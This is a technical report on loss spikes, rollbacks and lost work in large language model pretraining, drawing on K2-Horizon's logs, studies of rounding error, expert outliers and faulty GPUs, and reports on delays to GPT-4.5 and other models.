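Four of the models trained stably, with at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The 7B model had 3.9, and the flagship had 13.8 in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2. The 7B model's deepest rollback erased 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run, and the cluster had to reprocess about 440 billion tokens.

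The number of loss spikes is a poor predictor of the work lost. The 3.7B model had 226 spike episodes and needed one short rollback, while the 32B model had fewer than half as many episodes but needed 13 rollbacks.

Bad training data can't explain the differences between models. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7B model had nearly five times as many episodes. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches and trained at the same peak learning rate, but one had 226 episodes and the other 33.

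For the flagship, 184 of the 267 loss-spike episodes in phase 1 and 38 of the 109 in phase 2 occurred on discarded branches. These counts overstate the number of separate problems, because a spike that recurs in a replay is counted again. One stretch near the end of phase 1 probably accounts for about a quarter of the 184.

### More than forty resumes from one checkpoint

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, much worse than the 12.4 a model would get by guessing evenly among 250,000 possible tokens. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same step. Of the ten attempts from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

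The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. At the last of these, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000, two checkpoints earlier, got it past the spike.

Automatic restarts work well after hardware failures because the software can replace the faulty machine. Here the problem was apparently already in the checkpoint saved at step 200,500, so each restart reloaded it. OPT-175B's engineers had encountered the same problem when they resumed too close to a divergence, and they examined several signals before choosing a checkpoint. K2-Horizon's monitor tracked only the loss and did not count failed restarts.

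Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, had a similar problem. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on adjusting batch sizes during training, PaLM had roughly 20 loss spikes, and Google's engineers resumed about 100 steps before each one and also skipped the batch that set it off. The batch was probably only part of the cause, because replaying the same batches from other PaLM checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026). K2-Horizon's replay from step 196,000 fits that finding.

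Liu and colleagues deliberately left the monitor without a limit, so that an engineer who saw repeated failures at one step would suspect the checkpoint and decide how far to go back. This avoids deep automatic rollbacks that discard good work, but it depends on someone responding quickly. The more than forty attempts suggest that nobody responded, or that the engineers kept hoping the next replay would get through. A rule that went back one more checkpoint after every two failures would have reached step 200,000 on the fifth attempt.

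The loop discarded few steps. If each attempt ran about 20 steps before it spiked, forty attempts wasted around 800, or 0.4% of phase 1. The delay in calendar time was larger. Forty restarts would take six and a half hours at Beam's median of 9.7 minutes each. If the monitor ordered them all, they took at least 20 hours, because it checked only every 30 minutes.

The monitor probably didn't trigger every restart in this stretch. In one replay from step 199,500, the run stopped within about six steps of the spike's start, too soon for the ten-step test, so an engineer or some other safeguard must have stopped it.

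### How much training the team discarded

Liu and colleagues publish no total for discarded steps, but their figures set limits on it. Every rollback erased at least 251 steps and no more than the deepest one did. In phase 1, 29 rollbacks with a maximum of 4,217 steps therefore erased:

at least 4,217 + 28 × 251 ≈ 11,200 steps

at most 29 × 4,217 ≈ 122,300 steps

The same calculation for each run gives the following ranges.

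| Model | Steps erased by rollbacks | As a share of steps kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 6,500–18,000 | 1.1–3.0% |
| 3.7B | 453 | 0.04% |
| 7B | 32,700–951,000 | 3.0–86% |
| 32B | 5,800–35,700 | 0.5–3.2% |
| 36B (4B active) | 3,100–10,400 | 0.3–0.9% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 11,200–122,300 | 5.4–58% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 6,300–41,400 | 2.6–17% |

The stable runs lost at most about 3% to rollbacks. For the 7B model, the upper limit is useless because it is calculated as if all 43 rollbacks were as deep as the deepest one.

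Across both phases, the flagship's rollbacks erased steps equal to between 4% and 36% of the 450,000 it kept. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since few rollbacks are likely to have been as deep as the deepest. If the others averaged 1,000 steps, the total would be about 46,000 steps, or 10%. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, those steps would have used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much as OPT-175B's whole run.

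These ranges leave out steps repeated after restarts from the latest checkpoint. Liu and colleagues count such restarts only for the flagship's mid-training, which took a further 57,000 steps and had 30 restarts and three rollbacks. The rollbacks erased 2,100 to 3,100 steps in total. If each restart repeated half of a 250-step checkpoint interval on average, the restarts repeated another 3,750. Together that is 10–12% of mid-training, even though Liu and colleagues describe its interruptions as far milder than those of pretraining. The rollbacks were shallower, at 1,249 steps or fewer each, but slightly more frequent per step than in phase 2.

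The institute's earlier K2 model, with 65 billion parameters, lost a similar share to two spikes. LLM360, the project under which the institute releases its open models, reports that the first lasted about 34 checkpoints and the second about eight. Together they made up about 12% of the 360 checkpoints in the run's main stage. The first went on for roughly 30,000 steps before the team returned to the checkpoint where it began. The flagship's monitor could catch a wide spike within half an hour, so the training it lost came from many smaller rollbacks.

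### How little warning the gradient norm gave

Engineers could save much of this work if they knew a spike was coming. One possible warning sign is the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. Liu and colleagues estimated how strongly a large gradient norm predicted a spike soon afterwards. Their estimate allowed for how recently the run had spiked or restarted, and for how many spikes it had just had.

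When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over the preceding ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added no measurable predictive power. Liu and colleagues don't treat the ten-step rise as a warning, because it may be the beginning of the spike itself.

The signal would also make a poor alarm. On the kept path of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would make a spike about seven times as likely, but that is still only one in 370 steps, so an engineer who stopped the run at every such reading would nearly always stop it unnecessarily.

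The loss may give earlier warning. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that were learning a simple form of arithmetic. The researchers set the thresholds for their warning rules on one group of runs and applied them to others. A rule based on how much the loss fluctuated from step to step, relative to its overall variation, warned of every spike in the new runs. A second rule, also based on recent losses, caught nearly all of them. These results may not carry over to a 375-billion-parameter language model, but the institute has released K2-Horizon's training logs, so others could test the same rules on them.

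### Why spikes continued late in training

In K2-V2's run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. K2-Horizon's spikes continued much later into its runs. The 7B and 3.7B models had 43% and 46% of their spikes in the first 40% of training, close to the 40% expected if spikes arrived at a constant rate.

Liu and colleagues think the learning rate is the likely reason. K2-V2's learning rate fell smoothly almost from the start, so later steps changed the parameters less. Five of the K2-Horizon models instead kept the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining. To get some of the benefit of a gradual decrease, the team averaged the last few checkpoints and lowered the rate only in mid-training. Only the 0.9B K2-Horizon model's learning rate fell during pretraining, to a tenth of the peak, and 91% of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of the run.

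Mid-training gives the hypothesis some further support. The first stage began at the same peak learning rate as pretraining and lowered it to a tenth of that. Its 32,500 steps had two spike episodes on the kept path, compared with nearly ten expected at phase 2's spike rate. But the training data and text length also changed, and the stage started from averaged checkpoints.

None of these comparisons isolates the learning rate. The 0.9B model was also the smallest, ran for about half as many steps and used smaller batches, while K2-V2 had a different training mix and design. Replayed steps also distort the flagship's figure. Without roughly 45 repeated spikes near steps 199,540 and 200,520, about 59% of its phase 1 episodes would fall in the first 40%, instead of 49%. Many spikes would still come late, and on the kept paths of all six models, where no step counts twice, half of the 977 episodes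 came after the first 40% of the run.

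## What causes loss spikes

K2-Horizon's logs record when each spike happened, but the team trained each model only once, so the logs aren't enough to tell one cause from another. Other researchers have caused spikes in small models on purpose, changing one thing at a time, and several developers of large models have traced the causes of their own spikes. The main suspected causes are rounding error, extreme values inside the network, odd training data and faulty chips.

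### Rounding error in the output layer

A language model ends with an output layer that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_V into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

Only the differences between logits affect the predicted probabilities. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do logits of 1,000 and 1,001. In exact arithmetic, all the logits could drift up or down by the same amount without changing the model's predictions.

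In practice, the average logit drifts during training. The output layer's gradient sums to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average unchanged. But AdamW, a very common optimiser, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its past gradients, which varies a lot between common and rare tokens. The rescaled updates no longer cancel out, so the average moves a little at each step. Higher learning rates and longer runs increase the drift.

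The drift matters because most large runs multiply in bfloat16, which has only eight binary digits of precision. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. If logits of 0 and 1 drift down to −1,025 and −1,024, both round to −1,024, and their probabilities change from 27% and 73% to 50% each.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, an October 2026 paper from Columbia University and three other institutions, tested whether this rounding can ruin a run. The researchers trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, or about 570 tokens per parameter. That is about 28 times the usual estimate of the most efficient budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. They varied the learning rate and the precision of the output layer, and left the other layers unchanged.

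Some runs looked healthy for most of training, but then their loss rose and never came back down. The researchers call these failures time-bomb spikes. For each setting, the table gives the number of failures in five runs with different random starting values. A dash marks a setting with no reported result.

| Peak learning rate | 32-bit output layer | Stored in 32 bits, multiplied in bfloat16 | bfloat16 throughout |
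|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Large runs normally use the middle setting. At the highest learning rate, runs with this setting failed later than runs that used bfloat16 throughout, and the 32-bit runs stayed stable to the end. The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but did no harm. In the bfloat16 runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Since the researchers changed only the precision, this is good evidence that rounding makes otherwise harmless logit growth cause failures.

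Computing the output layer in 32 bits is the most direct remedy, but this layer performs one of the largest multiplications in the model, and 32-bit logits take up twice the memory of 16-bit ones. The researchers therefore compared three ways to stop the logits from growing that need less compute and memory.

Google introduced the first of them, z-loss, while training PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

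loss = prediction error + λ (log Z)², where Z = e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V)

The researchers set the penalty's weight, λ, to 0.0001, as Google did. Logits of 0 and 1 then add about 0.0002 to the loss, while logits of −1,025 and −1,024 add about 105, so training pushes them back towards zero. Another remedy, μ-centering, subtracts the average of the output layer's rows from every row after each step.

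The researchers themselves proposed changing the optimiser. They kept AdamW for most of the model but trained the output layer by gradient descent with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients without rescaling them. OPT-175B's engineers had switched their whole model to plain gradient descent, and training soon stalled. Changing only one layer avoided that problem, but the layer needed an unusually long running average (a momentum of 0.99 rather than 0.9) because it otherwise learned rare tokens too slowly.

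All three remedies prevented the time-bomb spikes in the 28-million-parameter models and kept the rounding error small. In the 404-million-parameter models, changing the optimiser gave the most stable training at extreme learning rates. It stayed stable at all seven rates tested, from 0.1 to 0.3, while AdamW failed at the top four. At the lowest precision, however, the new optimiser reached a noticeably higher loss than the other remedies.

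The rounding of the logits may not be the whole explanation. With a corrected loss formula, which fixes a separate rounding error in the gradient, none of the five runs using the usual mix of 32-bit storage and bfloat16 multiplication failed within the 16 billion tokens. Some of the damage in the usual setup therefore probably comes from how the software computes the loss. The logits and their rounding errors kept growing, however, so a longer run might have failed. With bfloat16 throughout, all five runs failed even with the corrected formula, but later.

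### Why skipping the bad batch only postpones the spike

The spikes in K2-Horizon's flagship run were mostly much shorter than a time bomb. The October study also reproduced these fast spikes, mostly in a model with 162 million parameters, and looked at which words caused them.

A few tokens accounted for most of each jump. In the worst case, the model had to predict "ery" after a passage ending in "The Command", to complete "Commandery". It gave an unrelated word fragment a logit of 782, and the loss on that one token was 610. Guessing evenly among its 50,260 tokens would have given a loss of 10.8. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Similar small edits elsewhere in the passage lowered the loss by about as much, so the researchers found no type of text that a developer could filter out in advance.

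They then tried to avoid the spikes during training. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well overall. They also tried skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restoring the optimiser to an earlier state, but new spikes soon followed and the average logit kept swinging sharply.

The researchers conclude that the weakness is in the parameters and the optimiser's state, and that the batch only exposes it. This fits what happened with PaLM and K2-Horizon, where replays from other checkpoints avoided the same spikes. Skipping the batch or restarting from a checkpoint saved just before the spike leaves the weakness in place.

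Changing the model's design worked much better. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers that pass between a model's other layers to a standard size. In five matched pairs of runs, one model in each pair learned an extra scaling factor for each number after this step. The five models with these factors trained smoothly, while the other five all had fast spikes. Many recent language models already have these factors, but the loss still spikes in some of them.

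### Extreme values in mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had loss spikes while training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes notable instability even though the normalisation layers had trainable scaling factors. Rollbacks helped only temporarily. When a spike occurred, the engineers consistently found extreme values in the model's mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

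DeepSeek suspects that the router and the extreme values make each other worse. Its engineers used anticipatory routing, which stops the router from updating in step with the rest of the network, and also limited the extreme values directly. Together these remedies kept training stable, but DeepSeek says it doesn't yet understand why they work.

The Chinese company StepFun found the same kind of extreme values before they did visible damage. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, trained on 4,096 GPUs. It reports one brief loss spike in the whole run of more than 17 trillion tokens, based on an unsmoothed plot of the loss that leaves out the first steps. K2-Horizon's 154 episodes on its flagship's kept path include small jumps that a reader might overlook on a plot, so the two figures probably exaggerate the difference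 between the runs.

StepFun monitored far more than the loss, with its GPUs sending nearly 6 million measurements per step to a separate server. Sending them added about a tenth of a second to each step. Collecting them inside the training loop would have taken several seconds and roughly doubled the step time.

These measurements showed that the outputs of one or two experts in some of the deepest layers were growing rapidly, while the output of the typical expert in the same layer stayed normal. The loss hardly changed, so monitoring only the loss would have missed the problem. StepFun recommends tracking the ratio of the largest expert output in a layer to the median one.

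StepFun compared two remedies for experts whose outputs grow too large. Shrinking an expert's parameters when this happened only delayed the growth, but limiting the intermediate values inside each expert stopped it. StepFun attributes the growth partly to very common word pairs, which one expert can learn to predict with near certainty by making its output ever larger. The optimiser can then worsen the growth by reinforcing the same narrow change at every step.

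### The optimiser's own arithmetic

That optimiser is Muon, which StepFun, DeepSeek and many other developers now use for most of a model's parameters. It adjusts each matrix of updates so that the parameters move by about the same amount in every direction. Calculating this adjustment exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

In early experiments, StepFun had sharp loss spikes that its models never recovered from. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, which suggested an occasional numerical error rather than a flaw in the model. In simulations, small bfloat16 rounding errors occasionally built up over Muon's repeated multiplications and produced enormous numbers. StepFun switched only this calculation to float16, and the spikes did not return.

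Float16 has fewer bits for range than bfloat16 but more for precision. Its narrow range caused trouble in training OPT-175B, but the numbers inside Muon apparently stay within that range, and precision matters more.

*InfiX-V1* (2026), on a model with 209 billion parameters from InfiX AI, blames low precision and extreme values for most of its spikes. The developers moved three small calculations to 32 bits:

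- The calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. In bfloat16 it caused noticeably more spikes, especially early in training.
- The router's scores. In bfloat16, two close scores can round to the same number, which can change which experts a token reaches.
- The counts of how many tokens each expert receives, which the software uses to balance the load. The format can't represent every whole number above 256, so a count that rises by one at a time would stick there.

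After obvious spikes partway through the run, InfiX AI capped extreme values in the affected experts. It set the cap at 16 because 99% of the values were below 10, so only outliers changed. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the cap. The whole pretraining run, on 13.4 trillion tokens, never needed a rollback or an emergency cut in the learning rate.

The two runs also help test whether a high learning rate caused K2-Horizon's late spikes. StepFun lowered its learning rate smoothly through most of pretraining, which should help if that explanation is right. InfiX AI held its rate almost constant for most of the run, much as K2-Horizon did, and still trained stably. A high learning rate late in training therefore doesn't cause many spikes by itself, though it may do so in a model without limits on its extreme values. InfiX AI also increased its batch size during training,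 up to about 100 million tokens, which makes each update less noisy. Because it made several of these changes together, their separate effects are unknown.

### One bad update or a slow build-up

A simpler idea is that a loss spike in a mixture-of-experts model follows one oversized update to one expert. Fujitake (2026) tested this in *EnergyCal* on a model with 4 billion parameters. An expert that receives no tokens in a step still has momentum from earlier steps, so the optimiser may update it. MuonH, a variant of Muon, rescales every update to a fixed length, so even weak leftover momentum can cause a full-sized update.

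Fujitake's method, EnergyCal, shrinks an expert's update when the signal is weak. It multiplies the update by

q = min(1, (ρ ÷ 0.8)ᵖ)

Here ρ measures the strength of the reshaped update, and p is 0.5 or 1. When p = 1, an update with a strength of 0.4 moves the expert half as far as usual.

The table shows the average of three runs for each method. The burden is the total amount by which the loss exceeded its recent median across all spike steps.

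| Optimiser | Spike episodes | Burden | Final loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuonH | 37.3 | 2,046 | 3.276 |
| MuonH with EnergyCal | 3.3 | 10 | 3.235 |
| Muon | 11.7 | 85 | 3.190 |
| Muon with EnergyCal (p = 1) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.186 |

The top two rows and the bottom two use different test text, so final losses are comparable only within each pair. The MuonH runs also differed in learning rate, so the comparison between the Muon runs is cleaner. In the Muon runs, EnergyCal removed 97% of the burden but improved the final loss by only 0.004. A method can therefore remove nearly all the spikes without making the model much better.

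EnergyCal's success doesn't prove that weak signals cause spikes. It shrank the experts' updates in the Muon runs by about 4% on average, and Fujitake did not test whether shrinking every expert's updates by 4% would have worked as well.

He did test individual updates. He saved the state of the model just before two spikes, picked out the experts that looked most dangerous, and changed a single update before letting training continue normally. Without any change, the loss rose at the next step from about 4.2 to 6.32 in one case and 6.91 in the other. Freezing the suspect experts gave the same two losses, and applying EnergyCal to every expert for that step gave 6.30 and 6.99. None of the 14 variations prevented a spike.

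Changing the experts' last update before these spikes came too late to prevent them. EnergyCal seems to work by acting on every update for thousands of steps, so the trouble probably builds up gradually, or lies in parts of the model that Fujitake did not change. The sample is only two spikes, which he chose for diagnosis, so they may not be typical. The result is consistent with the failure of batch skipping, where the model was also vulnerable before the triggering batch arrived.

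### Odd training data

Data can still move the loss, mostly through batches that are unusually hard or easy to predict. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) covers a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains. It traces two spikes at the very start of training to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times. JetBrains then removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens, or 1% of the sequence length.

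The two early spikes may have been drops in loss rather than rises. A model easily learns to predict a repeated token, which lowers the loss, and elsewhere in the report Kojic and colleagues attribute periodic drops to sequences of repeated tokens. They don't say how large the two early spikes were or whether the loss rose or fell.

Kojic and colleagues found a clear pattern of downward loss spikes, 16 in each training phase. The spikes came from documents long and repetitive enough to yield several identical 8,192-token pieces. The software sorted the pieces by a code calculated from their contents, so identical pieces ended up side by side. Each phase consisted of 16 blocks of data sorted in the same way, so the duplicates appeared at about the same point in each block. The team measured no effect on training and left the duplicates in, since removing them from the prepared data would have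 been difficult.

Abrupt changes in the data mixture may also trigger loss spikes. InfiX AI changed its mixture gradually and credits this with fewer spikes. But data can't explain most of K2-Horizon's spikes.

### Faulty chips

Silent data corruption can damage a model that would otherwise train well. The cause may be a manufacturing defect that testing missed, or one that developed as the chip wore out. Many defective chips fail only at certain temperatures or voltages, or on certain inputs, so they can pass a routine check and then fail again under load.

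Google estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption would affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Meta's rate for Llama 3 was similar, at one event every nine days.

Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors in Meta's 32,000-GPU job to seven machines. Each machine stopped the job about five times on average, which suggests that engineers could have avoided most of the interruptions by identifying the faulty machines sooner. But some investigations took several hours and others several days, far longer than an ordinary recovery.

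In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 were in a single expert in one layer. Engineers traced the jump to a server using the map of which machine held which part of the model, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Corruption that spreads through many parameters would be harder to trace this way. Meta discovered some of these faults only when it evaluated the model, after training had continued on corrupted numbers.

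To find such machines directly, Meta built a test that exploits repetition. Two correct training runs normally differ slightly, because some GPU operations don't give exactly the same answer every time. That variation hides small errors. The test makes training exactly repeatable:

1. Engineers fix the order of the data and switch off or replace the operations whose results vary.
2. A single machine trains for a set number of steps and saves a checkpoint.
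3. The test repeats the same training and compares the saved state of each GPU.
4. Healthy hardware produces identical checkpoints every time, so a mismatch reveals a fault.

Meta can also look for the machine whose results differ from the rest. Detecting a chip that fails only occasionally may take many repetitions.

### What a bad chip does to the model

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports experiments by researchers at Nvidia, the University of Rochester and Duke University on how much a defective GPU damages training. They simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results that escaped the chip's own error checks. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training small language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters, in 7,664 complete runs.

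The faults affected training in four ways. Sometimes the loss jumped and recovered, and sometimes it jumped and kept climbing. In other runs it settled slightly above normal without producing an invalid number. In the cases that were hardest to detect, the loss looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. K2-Horizon's loss monitor would probably have missed the last two kinds.

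Results for the 124-million-parameter model depended on the number format. A run counted as changed if its perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, differed by more than 1% from that of a fault-free run.

| Number format | Crashed | Finished, but changed | Finished, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| bfloat16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| 8-bit | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

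The 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a model with undetected damage. A crash may be better for the developer because it reveals the fault, though it forces a restart. These percentages depend on the mix of faults the researchers simulated, so they don't predict how often a real defect would ruin a run. Faults that occurred on 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity, and the researchers expect most real defects to be active only rarely.

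Damage also depended on where and when the error occurred. An error in the gradient for a GPU's parameters did little harm, because the optimiser averages it with the gradients from the other GPUs and with earlier steps. Errors in the calculations before that point did much more harm. Faults early in training did more damage than later ones.

Some models with a nearly normal loss did worse on two tests of language understanding, so a model can be damaged even if its loss curve looks healthy. The growing distance between the parameters is weaker evidence of harm, because small disturbances early in a run can lead to different parameters that work equally well.

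### How far small models are a guide to large ones

Almost all the controlled experiments used small models, and several of their settings were far from normal. The October study provoked its spikes with learning rates of up to 0.3, while DeepSeek, StepFun and InfiX AI used peaks of 0.0002 to 0.00035. With the usual mixture of precisions, no small model failed at a rate below 0.03, roughly a hundred times those peaks. The small models were also trained with small batches of 131,072 tokens and without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters from growing. The researchers found that small batches bring the late failures forward and weight decay delays them, so both choices made failure more likely than in a normal run.

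Training for longer than the efficient budget doesn't seem to be dangerous by itself. Kojic and colleagues trained Mellum 2 on nearly 900 tokens per parameter, more than the October study's 570, and list no late failure among its stability problems. They used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay.

The rounding mechanism is still plausible in large models. Google first saw growing logits in PaLM, a very large model, and DeepSeek and InfiX AI both train their output layers with AdamW, the optimiser that produces the drift. The drift also builds up with each step, and K2-Horizon's flagship trained for 450,000 steps, compared with about 122,000 for the 28-million-parameter models. But the failure rates in the small experiments are a poor guide to how often the mechanism would ruin a full-scale run.

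The small models are a worse guide to the fast spikes. Learned scaling factors nearly eliminated them in the October study, but DeepSeek used the same factors and still had spikes. The study's models had no experts, so they could not develop the extreme expert outputs that DeepSeek, StepFun and InfiX AI found. Fujitake's model had experts, but he trained it on only 1.3 billion tokens, about a third of a token per parameter. The experts in StepFun's model began to go wrong as they specialised during the main stage of training, which such a short run may never reach.

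Simulated runs with a faulty chip differ from larger real runs mainly in how much the other GPUs dilute an error. The simulations averaged each gradient over 16 complete copies of the model, which cut an error in one copy's gradient to a sixteenth. Meta's 98,000-GPU test used only 12 copies, so it would dilute an error slightly less. Larger clusters also have more chips that could be defective. The simulations allowed only one faulty GPU at a time, whereas Meta found seven faulty machines in a single recurring job.

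Reports on large runs describe real spikes, but the developers usually changed several things at once and had no second run to compare. StepFun and InfiX AI came closest to a controlled experiment at full scale when they compared training with and without limits on extreme values. The limits helped both times, which makes extreme values in the experts the best-supported cause of spikes in large mixture-of-experts models. There must be other causes too, since K2-Horizon's 7B model had hundreds of spikes and apparently has no experts.

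## Reported delays: GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and DeepSeek on Huawei chips

Reflection, Meta and the K2-Horizon team published enough about their runs for outsiders to work out where much of the time went. Most developers publish no such records, so when one of their models is late, the evidence usually comes from leaks, interviews and company statements. The best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek's R1. Failures during training were probably the main cause only in DeepSeek's case.

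A model can be late for four main reasons:

- Interruptions: something breaks, and the run stops, repeats work or slows down.
- Late clusters: the chips the developer planned to use aren't ready in time.
- Disappointing results: the run works, but the model isn't as good as the developer wanted.
- Release decisions: the developer has a usable model and holds it back, or gives its staff and chips to another project.

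More reliable chips would prevent only the delays that come from interruptions. The causes of delay can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a faulty chip can make a model slightly worse without stopping the run, and the developer may see only a disappointing result.

| Model | Expected | What happened | Who gave the expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Mid-2024 | Released 27 February 2025 | Anonymous sources, describing Microsoft's expectations |
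| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, then June, then autumn or later | Not released in 2025 | Anonymous sources |
| DeepSeek R2 | May 2025 | No model of that name in 2025 | Anonymous sources |

All three expected dates come from unnamed people, so even the length of each delay is uncertain.

### GPT-4.5's timetable

OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 under the code name Orion and released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024 (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* reproduces long extracts from the article). Measured against that date, GPT-4.5 was about eight months late.

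In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded discussion in which members of the GPT-4.5 team described the project. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, quotes them saying that the project began about two years earlier and that they worked on it for about a year before the training run started, so the run began around spring 2024. A Bloomberg article, which also appeared as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, reported that an initial round of training ended that September.

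| Period | Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 to spring 2024 | Planning and trial runs | 12 months |
| Spring to September 2024 | Main training run | 5 months |
| September 2024 to February 2025 | Post-training and release | 5 months |

Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, partly by using people's ratings of its answers. It took months, so a mid-2024 release would have required the main run to end around the start of that year, but the run had not yet begun by then. If these dates are right, most of the delay relative to Microsoft's expectation arose before the main run started. The team's figures were rough ("two years ago or so"), and the run could easily have started two or three months earlier or later.

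Failures during the main run could have lengthened only the middle stage. If that run overran as badly as OPT-175B's, which took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the computing required, failures added two to two and a half months, less than a third of the eight-month delay.

Problems in the trial runs may have caused further delay. The Journal reported at least two large training runs, each lasting months and costing about half a billion dollars in computing. According to TechSpot's summary, the first went slower than expected, which suggested that a full-scale run would take extremely long. The first run must therefore have been smaller than full scale, and it was probably one of the "very large de-risking runs" the team mentioned in the discussion. Developers do trial runs to find such problems before committing a whole cluster, so part of the time they take is planned.

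### What went wrong during the run

The team started the main run with known problems still unsolved. One member said they had to balance fixing problems first against delaying the launch unreasonably. Starting this way on new hardware led to many failures early in the run. The failure rate fell sharply as the engineers came to understand the machines.

The early part of the run was also slow. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same discussion, includes a remark that the completion date on the team's status tracker moved from "let's say, two years to something tangible". If the run took five months, a two-year estimate implies that it began at roughly a fifth of its average speed. Each month at that speed would have put it about 24 days behind the average pace. Performance improved greatly once the team had fixed a few of the problems, and some changes made during the run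 helped more than the team had expected.

One software bug persisted well into the run. It crashed the job about once every 100 to 1,000 steps, which a team member said was easy to dismiss. OpenAI's step time isn't public, but Meta's largest runs take about 20 seconds per step. At that speed, the job would crash every 33 minutes at the higher rate or every five and a half hours at the lower one. Ten-minute restarts would then take up about 23% or 3% of the run's time, not counting repeated work. The lower figure is more plausible, since engineers were tempted to ignore the bug.

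OpenAI's engineers had several unexplained faults at once and voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause, which had received the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library that most AI developers use. OpenAI had written its own code for most of the heavy arithmetic and used PyTorch's only for less important operations, one of which ran a part of the library's code that few other users reach. Fixing the bug resolved a series of faults that had seemed unrelated.

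Other alarms were harmless. A team member guessed that when the run looked really bad, it turned out fine about half the time. Each alarm still took engineers' attention, and hundreds of people worked on GPT-4.5, which took up almost all of OpenAI's effort.

OpenAI also needed more chips than any one of its clusters had. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team had to spread training across several clusters and change how the software managed the state of the run. He said the resulting system was "at the edge of what we could keep up with" and that a run ten times larger would mainly need better fault tolerance. The team had planned the project around a large new cluster, and late delivery could have delayed the start, but nobody quoted in either set of notes blames it.

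OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, played down reports that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the GPT-4.5 run a couple of times. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, he said OpenAI often deliberately stops its training runs to analyse and adjust them, and had done so with GPT-4 and its reasoning models too.

### Whether GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI

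The press reports of late 2024 focused on Orion's quality. Two people told Bloomberg that the model had not performed as well as OpenAI wanted. It did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because there was too little code to train on. The Information, a technology news site, reported smaller gains than earlier models had achieved (Gülen, 2024, *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges*).

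Gülen also writes that Orion matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training. This is weak evidence either way. Orion was meant to use roughly ten times as much computation as GPT-4, so a fifth of its training used about twice as much as all of GPT-4's. Matching GPT-4 at that point was about what the extra computation would suggest, and Orion's later progress would be stronger evidence.

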